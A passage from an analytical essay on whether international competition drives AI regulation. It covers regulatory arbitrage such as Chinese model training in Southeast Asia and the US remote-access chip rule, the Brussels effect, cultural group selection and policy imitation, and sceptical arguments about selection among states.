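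The result changes if most companies would stay. Let m be the share of the strict country's industry that would leave. A government that loosens its rules then gains 5 × m points of industry and loses 3 points of safety, so loosening is worthwhile only if m is greater than 0.6. If testing were worth 6 points instead of 3, neither government would loosen its rules even if every company were ready to leave.

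Governments have to guess m, the share of developers that would leave, and companies have good reason to exaggerate it. A government that expects 80 per cent of its developers to leave will loosen its rules even if the true figure is 10 per cent. A race to the bottom can therefore happen with almost no migration, which makes the view hard to test by counting how many companies move.

### Why some countries want to attract companies that avoid rules elsewhere

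The example treats both governments as reluctant to loosen their rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, explain why some governments may be eager to loosen theirs. They describe a game in three steps. First, a government regulates what happens inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the regulated activity abroad while still trying to serve the same customers. If they move it, the government either tolerates the move or extends its law to conduct abroad.

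Google Books is one of their examples of a successful move. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad exception for fair use, and showed short extracts to readers in Europe. The copying that might have broken European law took place outside Europe. A government can respond to such moves by changing the law. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to produce such data in response to a warrant wherever they keep it.

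When several countries compete, companies can share their gains from arbitrage with the host country. Ireland long advertised low taxes and light regulation. Technology companies settled there, paid high salaries and increased Irish exports, which gave Ireland more reason to please them. Other EU countries bore much of the cost, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar incentives. Ireland's low taxes make it hard to say how much the light regulation mattered.

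Lancieri and colleagues identify four arrangements that can result once governments respond to companies and to one another.

| Arrangement | What happens | Example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection | Potentially high, because countries can follow their own preferences without making products much more expensive |
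| International harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules | Review of company mergers | Mostly positive if governments agree voluntarily and are well informed |
| Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect | Companies apply one large market's strict rule everywhere | USB-C sockets on iPhones | Positive only if the savings from selling one product outweigh the loss of national differences |
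| Fragmentation | Each country insists on its own rules at any cost | Rules on online content | Positive only if the national rules are worth the higher prices, lower quality and lost services |

A race to the bottom is not one of the four, but it could lead to a bad kind of harmonisation, in which countries end up with similar rules because companies have persuaded them all to put business interests first. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues call this the ultimate risk.

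However, they predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation rather than common rules in the near future, because governments regard AI as too important to let foreigners regulate it. If they are right, rivalry between states partly protects national rules from companies that can move abroad, since a government that treats AI as a matter of security will accept losses to keep it under its own control. But the framework has no equations or estimates, so it is easier to use for sorting past cases than for predicting which arrangement AI will produce.

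### Chinese AI training in Southeast Asia

The clearest case of AI work moving to avoid a rule involved an American export control. The United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from the same chips in other countries. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to OODA Loop's summary of the same reporting, offshore training increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. One data centre operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant".

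Host governments welcomed the business, much as Ireland had. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that governments across Southeast Asia introduced supportive policies. In 2026 Thailand approved an 842 billion baht (about $24.8 billion) project by ByteDance's TikTok to add servers there. The data centres also served strong local demand from online shopping, so not all of this investment was arbitrage.

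By early November 2026, Chinese companies expected Washington to close the gap that let them use restricted chips remotely. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate this access, but the Senate had not yet acted. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, describes companies contacting data centres abroad to reserve capacity while they still could.

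The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, then acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing chips between linked sites. Operators that already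 serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) reported a week later that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to buyers in the four Asian countries. Yicai Global described the halt as temporary and reported that lenders were delaying a loan extension for a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. An industry insider expected Chinese companies to build new data centres at home with Chinese chips, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns.

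These events show that companies can move training quickly when they have a strong reason. They also fit the three steps Lancieri and colleagues describe, since the United States restricted exports, companies moved their computing, and the United States extended its rule. The new rule depends on who owns the customer, so a Chinese company gains nothing by moving its training from Malaysia to another country.

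The case is much weaker evidence of a race to the bottom in AI safety. Chinese companies went abroad for better chips, not lighter testing requirements, and the United States responded by making its rule stricter. It could do so because AI developers worldwide depend on chips covered by American law. A country trying to keep its developers from moving abroad to avoid a safety test would rarely have as much control over their suppliers.

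### Withheld products, sandboxes and threats

There is less evidence that companies move in response to AI laws themselves. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. This affected users, so it was more than a threat. But it put pressure on European lawmakers, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is avoiding a legal risk or bargaining for a weaker law. Neither company had to move development work out of Europe to withhold its models.

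Arbitrage could also happen inside the EU. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) examined the preparations of all 27 member states as of June 2025 and warned that national authorities might interpret the same law differently, and that companies might then choose the most convenient sandbox. Governments have a motive to compete because an early sandbox can attract AI businesses to a country.

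This prediction concerns schemes that were mostly still in preparation. The possible gain is also limited, because a sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules or give a company a presumption that its system complies. Ahern thinks some companies may not apply, partly because they worry about confidentiality. A regulator could compete by offering quicker answers and better advice, which would not necessarily weaken protection.

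There is no well-known case of a leading AI developer moving its headquarters to escape an AI safety law. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare" even among companies that sell digital goods. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies exploiting gaps in the AI Act, though much of the Act had yet to take effect when they wrote.

Companies may also find it cheaper to alter a product so that the law classifies it differently than to move to another country. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a human reviewer to an AI system and argue that it is no longer autonomous enough for the Act to cover. They compare this with seed producers who responded to European rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, methods the rules did not cover. Such tactics can weaken a rule, but they are not selective migration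 because no company moves between countries.

Threats to move are easier to find than actual moves. Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies used the race for innovation to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The governor gave other reasons, including that the bill covered only the largest models. If the companies' pressure was decisive, fear of falling behind stopped the bill without any developer having to move.

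### What happened with tax, labour and the environment

Governments have competed for decades in other fields to attract companies that can move, and the results have been less consistent than the theory predicts. Corporate tax fits the theory best. The average headline rate worldwide fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to less than 25 per cent by 2020. But rates did not fall to zero, and corporate tax revenue held up as a share of national income in most rich countries, partly because governments removed exemptions as they cut rates. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, in an attempt to stop countries from undercutting one another.

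*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) followed 135 countries over 18 years and found that labour standards in one country tended to fall when they fell in others, as the theory predicts. The link was stronger for how governments treated workers in practice than for the laws they had passed. If AI follows the same pattern, a government might keep a strict safety law but employ too few inspectors to enforce it, and a comparison of laws alone would miss much of the decline in standards.

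The evidence on environmental rules is more reassuring. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the research of the time and found little evidence that strict rules had done much harm to competitiveness. Compliance was a small part of production costs in most industries, and multinational companies often built modern, cleaner plants even in countries that did not require them. In terms of the relocation example, the saving was usually smaller than the cost of moving. Later studies found larger effects in some heavily polluting industries.

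### What makes AI easier or harder to move

None of those industries can move in quite the same way as AI. To move, a steel company has to build a new steelworks, but an AI developer can rent computing power abroad and send its data there over a network. A director of the data centre company GDS Holdings told Asia Times that American export controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of data. A small developer that rents all its computing power and sells online can move even more easily. It is like the companies that sold digital tokens to investors around the world in 2017. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) argues that these companies could respond cheaply to tougher American enforcement by shifting their sales to Europe, because anyone with an internet connection could buy from them.

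Large developers are harder to move. Their researchers have homes and families, and their investors and business partners often work nearby. They also need enormous amounts of electricity and chips, which few countries can supply quickly. A developer that owns its data centres cannot move the buildings, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Strict rules may therefore influence where new investment goes long before any company leaves, and a count of relocations would not show this.

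How easily a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on the type of rule as well as the type of company. The AI Act applies to systems placed on the EU market wherever the provider is based, so a developer that still sells there cannot escape it by moving away. A rule about training is easier to avoid. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues note that this law may not cover training outside the EU. A developer therefore has a reason to train elsewhere and sell the model in the EU.

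Company mobility should therefore put more pressure on rules about how and where developers train models than on rules about the products they sell. It should also affect small countries more than large ones. A company loses little by leaving a market of five million people, so that country's government has little bargaining power unless it controls something else developers need.

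## The view that good rules spread because governments copy successful states

A government can copy the rules of countries that are doing well, without first losing a war or an industry. If good rules help make countries successful, this copying, called selective imitation, spreads good rules, and it can do so within a few years while every state survives. Selective imitation supports the most hopeful of the four views about AI rivalry.

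*Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) supports this hope with a mathematical model in which a norm that benefits a group can spread quickly to other groups if people copy those who do well, sometimes including people outside their own group.

### How a better norm spreads without any group dying out

*Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins, 2012) describes Boyd and Richerson's example of a population in which puritans disapprove of drinking and tolerant people do not mind it. Drinking does long-term harm that some people ignore, and disapproval discourages them from drinking, so a puritan population is better off overall. But puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, and life is unpleasant for whoever is in the minority. Members of an isolated group therefore end up sharing one norm, which may be the worse one.

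The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a lesson that assigns the 2002 paper as reading, gives a numerical example of the problem. Here, A stands for the better norm and B for the other. People interact with members of their own group and earn points that depend on both people's norms.

| | Meets a follower of A | Meets a follower of B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 3 | 0.5 |
| Follows B | 2 | 1 |

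Everyone starts with 1 point and gains another from meeting a follower of A. Two followers of A gain a further point by working together, while a follower of A who meets a follower of B loses half a point. If p is the share of the group that follows A, the average payoffs are

A: 3p + 0.5(1 − p)

B: 2p + (1 − p)

The two payoffs are equal when p is one third. Above that share, followers of A do better, other people copy them, and A takes over. Below it, A dies out, even though everyone earns 3 points in an all-A group and only 1 in an all-B group. In general, the threshold is h / (δ + h), where δ is the bonus for following A together and h is the loss from following it alone.

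In the first of two groups, 60 per cent of people follow A, so it takes over. In the second, only 10 per cent do. They earn 0.75 points on average while the rest of their group earns 1.1, so A disappears there if nobody looks outside the group.

The lesson then lets people occasionally compare themselves with an outsider. The larger the difference in payoff, the more likely a person is to switch. Under the lesson's formula, somebody who earns 1 point and sees an outsider earning 3 has an 88 per cent chance of copying that outsider. But the convert still deals with neighbours who follow B, so the convert's payoff falls to about half a point, and each comparison with a neighbour carries a 62 per cent chance of switching back. When 1 per cent of comparisons were with outsiders, A did not catch on. At 2 per cent, the number of converts fluctuated until it passed the threshold, and A took over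 the second group too, without anyone moving or either group dying out.

Followers of A give one point to everyone they meet. This cannot help A spread within a group, because followers of B receive the point too, but it does help A spread between groups. Without that point, the outsider would earn 2 points instead of 3, and the chance of copying would fall to 73 per cent.

### How much contact the groups need

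Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, explain that this process works only if people respond strongly to differences in payoff, relative to the rate at which customs flow in from outside. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people who made 2 per cent of their comparisons with outsiders. Only about a fifth of the variation remained between groups when people responded weakly, compared with about four fifths when they responded strongly, because most groups then settled firmly on one norm or the other.

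For a better norm to spread, people must also compare themselves with only a few neighbouring groups. Suppose one group in 500 has found such a norm. If people pick outsiders at random from all the other groups, hardly anyone observes a member of the successful group, and the norm does not spread. But if each group has just two neighbours, people in a group next to the successful one make half of their outside comparisons with it. That can be enough to push their group past the threshold, then the next group, and so on.

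In earlier models by Lehmann, Feldman and several colleagues, cultural learning instead made cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd and colleagues attribute this result to the models' assumptions that people respond weakly to payoffs or mix completely in every generation. They consider a strong response to payoffs more realistic, because new norms and practices often spread through a whole society in less than a generation.

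A government can make a better norm compulsory so that no AI developer is put at a disadvantage by following it alone, but the country may then be at a disadvantage until enough others adopt the norm. For example, a testing certificate is worth little to an exporter if no foreign government recognises it, so the first country to require one may bear costs that later countries avoid.

Governments also tend to compare whole countries, by growth or investment, while the people in Boyd and Richerson's model compare individuals. Comparing whole countries should favour good norms. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that earlier theoretical work found cooperation does best when people choose whom to copy by group success alone.

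### Learning, emulation, competition and coercion

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Political scientists usually sort the reasons into four mechanisms. The first two columns of the table give these mechanisms and their definitions, roughly as *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) defines them. The last column shows how the definition of selective imitation applies to each.

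| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the policy | Is it selective imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials use other countries' experience to estimate what the policy would do | Yes, if they copy what worked |
| Emulation | The policy, or the country that has it, enjoys prestige | Only if the prestige comes from success |
| Competition | The government wants to attract or keep economic resources | No |
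| Coercion | A powerful country or international organisation demands it | No |

Even then, copying a norm counts as cultural group selection only if the norm helped cause the success. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* sets the same condition.

Competition for companies is a form of selective migration if the companies move. If they only threaten to, the government is reacting to the fear of losing them and may have no successful country in mind. Coercion spreads the rules of strong countries, and it can be part of group selection if those rules made the countries strong. Prussia's tax administration, for example, may have strengthened Prussia before Prussia imposed it on Silesia.

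Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They use two childhood examples to distinguish learning from emulation, which they call "imitation". A child who stays away from a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

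Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn by how widely a policy had spread among other cities in the same state, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had the policy. They also considered economic effects on nearby cities, and state laws that made local ones unnecessary or illegal. All four mechanisms affected what cities did. Officials in large cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business and relied less on imitation. The influence of a bigger neighbour faded sooner than the other effects.

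If countries resemble cities in this respect, the governments of small countries will be the most likely to copy a leading AI power without checking whether its rules work. But Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of whether the rules succeeded in each city. They treated wide adoption as a sign that cities had learned from others, which was reasonable for smoking rules because health researchers had shown that the rules worked and cities rarely repealed them. Most AI rules have no such record yet, so wide adoption would be poor evidence that governments had learned anything.

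The same event can also trigger several mechanisms at once. When a neighbouring city bans smoking in restaurants, officials can study the results, worry about where diners will go and want to look equally progressive. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, call the four usual mechanisms a "patchy set" and propose a more systematic typology.

There is some direct evidence that national governments look to successful countries. Gilardi describes a study by Simmons and Elkins of how 182 countries loosened or tightened their rules on capital flows, foreign payments and exchange rates. A government was more likely to change its policy after similar changes in countries that were growing fast, competed with it for capital or shared its main religion. Selective imitation predicts the link with growth, but the link with religion is more likely to be emulation, since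 a shared faith does not make an exchange-rate policy work better. Both links suggest that governments watch a limited set of countries, as the model's cascade requires.

### When companies carry a strict rule abroad

A strict rule can spread even if no foreign government admires it. After California tightened its emission standards in the 1970s, car makers had to meet them or give up a large market. Manufacturers that had already paid to develop cleaner cars had reason to want the same standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect.

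The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them everywhere or because governments copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, argues that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn an EU standard into a global one. Her argument depends on two decisions that companies make.

A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. Let V be the yearly profit it would earn there before paying for compliance, and C the yearly cost of making a compliant product. As a first approximation, it stays if

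V > C

It then decides what to sell in the rest of the world. Let D be the cost of maintaining a second, non-compliant version, and L the profit it would lose outside the EU by selling the compliant version there. It applies the EU rule worldwide if

D > L

The company should count the smaller of D and L in the first decision too, because it has to bear that in either case. The full condition for staying is that V exceeds C plus the smaller of D and L.

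Suppose V is €50 million, C is €20 million, D is €12 million and L is €8 million. The company nets €22 million from operating in Europe if it sells one compliant version everywhere, and €18 million if it keeps two versions. It therefore sells one version, and customers in Brazil or Canada get a product that meets EU rules. If L rises to €15 million, keeping two versions becomes cheaper, and EU rules no longer shape the product sold elsewhere. If instead V falls to €25 million, the company leaves Europe, even though V is still larger than C.

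Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used similar reasoning to make a forecast about the EU AI Act while it was still a proposal. The EU's AI market is large and multinational companies serve much of it, which raises V. If customers keep buying when a product becomes more expensive or loses a function, V stays high and L stays low. L may fall further if foreign customers take EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy.

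D depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge. A company can show a label on AI-generated images in one country and hide it in another with little extra work. A rule that affects how a model is trained could require the company to train and maintain two models, which would make D far higher. But such a rule affects other countries only if it covers every model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

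Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the EU's AI Act abroad. They thought this most likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, which included medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal tools. They expected this category to cover 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They were more doubtful about credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional and companies have less reason to sell the same product everywhere. They also expected developers of general-purpose models to meet some EU requirements so that other companies could build compliant products on them.

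### When governments copy the EU's text

Lawyers distinguish the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies choose to sell EU-compliant products, from the de jure effect, in which foreign legislatures choose to copy EU laws. Privacy Laws & Business points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, owes much of its fame abroad to countries that adopted significant parts of it in their own laws, which is not the market process Bradford describes.

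Siegmann and Anderljung give several reasons why a legislature might copy an EU law on AI. It may expect the EU's rules to be good and to suit its own aims, or the EU may promote them in international negotiations and press for them through trade agreements. A similar law at home also costs local companies little extra if they already comply to sell in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to borrow from the AI Act, because it had borrowed from EU laws before, but they did not expect it to copy protections against the state's own use of AI.

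Only the first of these reasons is selective imitation. The others depend on the EU's market or its bargaining power, and the EU had both long before it had an AI law. A badly designed rule could therefore spread as far as a good one. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argue that if the EU's rules are likely to spread, designing them well matters to the whole world.

Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that trade can raise standards, though it improves written rules more reliably than practice. Gilardi reports that more companies were certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, in countries that traded heavily with places where certification was common. Labour rights also improved in countries whose trading partners protected workers well, but laws improved more than their implementation. Davies and Vadlamannati found that when labour standards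 declined, implementation weakened more than the laws did, so a country might copy Europe's AI law and still enforce it less and less.

Other writers have been more cautious than Siegmann and Anderljung about how far the AI Act will spread. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect in June 2022, two months before their report. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, go further, arguing that the Act can reduce the global reach of EU policy. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* says it is too early to measure whether the Act has set a world standard, since much of its implementation is unfinished. But it concludes from the market for AI and the content of the Act that the theory may overestimate the Act's influence. These are all forecasts, and they disagree mainly about how far companies and governments outside Europe will follow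 the Act.

### Two cases of states copying a successful one

The spread of the Prussian military system in the nineteenth century is a clear example of governments copying a successful rival. Prussia trained young men for a few years and then kept them as reservists, so it could call up a large army in a crisis. A permanent general staff planned how to move that army by railway. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and led the German states to victory over France in 1871, other governments studied its methods. France made military service compulsory in principle in 1872, and Russia followed in 1874. Japan had used French instructors, but in 1885 it brought in a Prussian officer, Jakob Meckel, to teach at its staff college. Chile hired another German officer, Emil Körner, in the same year.

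The governments of Russia, Japan and Chile saw Prussia win with its methods and imported them within two decades, though no Prussian army had conquered these countries. Conquest would have spread the methods far more slowly. But fear of war drove much of the copying, so the case also partly supports the view that rivalry rewards power.

Huang and Kang argue that early East Asian states copied without pressure from war. *State Formation in Korea and Japan, 400–800 CE* (2021) argues that centralised states formed in both countries a thousand years before they did in Europe, and attributes this to emulation and learning. China dominated the region, and rulers in Korea and Japan adopted Chinese forms of government, including ministries and provinces with centrally appointed officials. In *The Absence of Bellicist Pressures in State Formation, 400–800 CE* (2022), Huang and Kang count only one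 war between the fourth and eighth centuries that involved Korea, Japan and China, the Korean War of Unification of 660 to 668. For much of the earlier period China was divided and posed no military threat.

That count makes the region look more peaceful than it was. Korea's kingdoms fought one another repeatedly, and Chinese armies invaded the northern kingdom of Goguryeo several times before 660. Still, Japan built a Chinese-style administration even though it faced little danger of a Chinese invasion for most of the period. If Huang and Kang are right, governments can import complex institutions because they admire them. A country might then copy the United States, China or the EU on AI even if none of them threatens it. But governments can admire a powerful country's bad institutions as easily as its good ones.

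### Copying the wrong thing

Officials can see that a country is successful much more easily than they can see why. After Prussia's victories, British infantry adopted a spiked dress helmet in 1878 and American infantry in 1881, but neither army had a general staff on the Prussian model until the twentieth century. The helmet was easy to see and copy, but it was not why Prussia had beaten France. In a more extreme example from the Cultural Evolution Society, members of Pacific "cargo cults" after the Second World War built wooden control towers and performed drills, hoping to become as rich as the American soldiers they had watched.

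*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* explains how visibility affects which practices spread. An antenna on a lobster boat shows neighbouring crews that there is a radio on board, so they can copy the practice. A good bookkeeping system is hidden from other crews and might spread only because groups without one tend to fail, which is a very slow process among modern states.

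The causes of a lead in AI can also be hard to copy, even for officials who understand them. Suppose the leading country has deep capital markets, plenty of advanced chips and few safety rules. A foreign parliament cannot create capital markets or chip factories by passing a law, but it can repeal its own safety rules in one session. It may therefore repeal them because that is the only part of the leader's position it can copy quickly, even if having few safety rules had nothing to do with the lead.

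Luck can mislead governments in the same way. Boyd and colleagues note that Japan's disastrous defeat in 1945 seems to have turned the country from militarism towards pacifism. The battles of the Coral Sea and Midway could easily have gone differently, and if the United States had then asked for peace, the Japanese might have concluded that militarism works. A country that neglects AI safety tests may likewise go several years without a serious accident, and its neighbours may decide that the tests are unnecessary.

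Good rules can also spread through the same confusion. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where low-status fishermen cooperate closely. A change in the weather makes fish the main source of food, so other villagers copy the fishermen's methods and pick up their cooperative habits too. Careful AI rules could spread like this if the country with the best chips and engineers also happened to test its models thoroughly. The rules that spread by imitation therefore depend heavily on which country is in the lead.

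Some copying is even more careless. Gilardi recounts that Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that it blacklisted itself, because Mexico's list had included Venezuela. The Venezuelan law also referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature.

Defenders of the view can reply that good rules can spread even if governments sometimes misjudge why a country succeeded. If good rules make success even slightly more likely, successful countries will have them slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, and repeated copying will favour them. This argument is sound for thousands of villages over many generations, but it is weaker for AI because only a few countries lead and most of the laws are new, so chance has a large influence on which rules appear to work.

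A better reply is that officials can examine a policy's effects directly. A government considering a smoking ban can compare cigarette use before and after other countries introduced one, and revise its expectations. Gilardi describes a study by Covadonga Meseguer that tested whether governments reason this way about privatisation and other market reforms. Meseguer calculated what officials should have believed about each reform's effect on growth, given results at home, in their region and worldwide. These estimates helped predict which governments adopted the reforms, though better for some policies than for others. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons likewise found that governments were more likely to sign investment treaties when other countries' experience suggested the treaties attracted foreign investment.

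These studies show that governments can learn from results, but the results are growth and investment, which every finance ministry already tracks. A government that learned well from those figures could still drop a rule whose main benefit is preventing accidents. To learn which safety rules work, officials would need comparable figures on harmful incidents, or on dangerous faults that testers found before release.

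With such figures, a government could take its research funding policy from the country with the best laboratories and its testing rules from a less powerful country with fewer accidents. Boyd and Richerson found that imitation allows good norms from different groups to combine, which is much harder when one group conquers the others.

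## The view that states are not under selection in any useful sense

Sceptics think ordinary politics already explains AI rules. Companies lobby, voters worry, ministries compete for authority and strong countries pressure weak ones. Calling the result "selection" may only rename it. Their four arguments concern the survival of states, their small number, the foresight of lawmakers and the meaning of Darwinian evolution.

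### States rarely die

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Many of the newcomers are tiny. Nauru and Tuvalu each have around 10,000 people, and Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868 but kept its independence through two world wars. If military competition removed weak states, these should have been among the first to disappear. The article *War, selection, and micro-states* argues that over the past two centuries, a state's legitimacy (roughly, other states' acceptance of its right to exist) has predicted its survival better than its military capacity has.

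Iraq overran Kuwait within about two days in August 1990 and then annexed it, but a US-led coalition restored its independence in less than seven months. Kuwait's oil gave other countries an extra reason to help, so the case does not prove that legitimacy is enough to save a state, but Kuwait's own army clearly did not save it. By the same reasoning, a country that regulates AI heavily and falls behind may become poorer or less influential, but it is unlikely to disappear.

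However, an institution can die out while the state that had it survives. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe a similar process among clans in highland New Guinea. When a clan lost a war and broke up, its customs could vanish even though most of its members survived and joined other clans. Likewise, Poland and Hungary kept their borders after 1989 but abandoned central planning. Their citizens had been able to compare their living standards with those of Western Europe for decades. Economic failure was not the only cause, since the Soviet Union had also stopped supporting the old governments.

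Counting the states that have disappeared therefore misses most of the ways selection could affect AI rules. But if states rarely disappear, selection has to work through growth, imitation and migration.

### There are few states and fewer AI powers

Selection produces predictable results when many groups compete, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose a careful safety regime gives a country a 60 per cent chance of outperforming a similar rival with a careless one. In 101 independent contests, the careful regime would win the majority about 98 per cent of the time. But it would lose 40 per cent of the time in a single contest, which is closer to the rivalry between the United States and China.

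Population geneticists use a rule of thumb that chance tends to outweigh selection when a trait's advantage is smaller than about one divided by the number of competitors. An advantage of half a per cent could therefore be enough to matter among 190 states, but it would have to be about 33 per cent among three AI powers. The rule comes from models of genes, so it is only a rough guide for states.

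*Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries* (Bendor and Shapiro, 2018) argues that war is more subject to chance than other areas of policy because there are too few players for luck to average out. Armed forces are also so tightly integrated that a small accident can affect the whole organisation, and there is no authority above the states to contain the damage.

One such accident happened in the American Civil War. In September 1862 Union soldiers found a copy of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's orders wrapped around some cigars. The Union commander moved against Lee's divided army, and the Battle of Antietam ended Lee's invasion of Maryland. President Lincoln then announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory, and the British government, which had been considering mediation, held back. Historians disagree about how much the lost orders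 mattered. But if the orders had not been lost and the Confederacy had won its independence, slavery would have survived in a new state partly by chance.

The argument leaves some room for selection. Bendor and Shapiro themselves say that the "selection environment" of international politics produced tightly integrated militaries. They also distinguish war from other kinds of policy, and AI regulation mostly passes through parliaments and civilian agencies, where a single mistake is less likely to be decisive.

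Those who think states are under selection can add that about 190 governments choose AI rules, even if only a few countries lead in the technology. More choices give selection more chances to work, but these choices are not independent. If a hundred governments copy a leader that owes its position to luck, they multiply the effect of one accident. Chance therefore makes it hard to predict which AI rules will spread through rivalry, even if success does affect which ones spread.

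### Lawmakers look ahead

Genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful, and natural selection explains how organisms can still come to look well designed. But laws have actual designers, who consult companies, estimate costs and study what other countries have done.

Pinker (2012) argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that if people invent an institution to meet a need they have recognised, its design comes from them and selection explains little about it. An AI law may suit a country because its drafters knew the country well. A historian could then explain the law by describing what the drafters wanted, who opposed them and what compromise they reached.

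Richerson, Boyd and Henrich accept that people do not innovate at random. They argue that deliberate invention makes cultural evolution faster, and that models can easily include it as long as people have limited knowledge and foresight. Lawmakers with limited foresight make informed guesses, and the results affect which guesses survive. If they could foresee everything, they would all immediately choose the best available rules and would learn nothing from later experience.

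AI lawmakers have limited foresight. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. They were designing the law deliberately, but they did not know what technology it would soon have to cover.

A government may weaken a rule because it fears companies will leave, before any has left. This is a harder problem for the evolutionary account, though a bargaining account explains it easily. The change would count as selection only if the fear came from seeing other countries lose or gain companies because of their rules. Some of what people call a race to the bottom may therefore be anticipation rather than selection.

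### Whether the process is Darwinian

Pinker also rejects the comparison with natural selection. He accepts that selection could act on groups if they split into daughter groups that inherited their parent's traits, apart from changes that arose blindly, and if the daughter groups then competed to make up a larger share of all groups. After many generations, this could produce results that nobody would expect from a single contest.

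Pinker argues that the usual examples do not involve groups that reproduce with variation. People call monotheistic religions successful because they have many followers and much territory, although they have not split into more religions than polytheism has. The Roman Empire grew by conquering the ancient world, rather than by descending from a long line of small Roman empires, each slightly different from its parent. Pinker compares such cases to a river that wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock behind, which we can explain without a theory of evolution.

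National AI ecosystems fail Pinker's test too. None has split into several countries that inherited its AI law and then competed with one another. The spread of English common law comes closer, because dozens of British colonies kept it after becoming independent. But that took centuries, and the colonies' lawmakers changed the law deliberately, so it does not meet all his conditions.

Supporters of cultural group selection use a less demanding definition. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, a reply by Richerson and colleagues to comments on their main article, requires only that groups vary, that the variation is inherited and that it affects success. By this standard, copying can take the place of reproduction. The reply reports that most commentators accepted some role for the process in human evolution, though some were much more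 sceptical.

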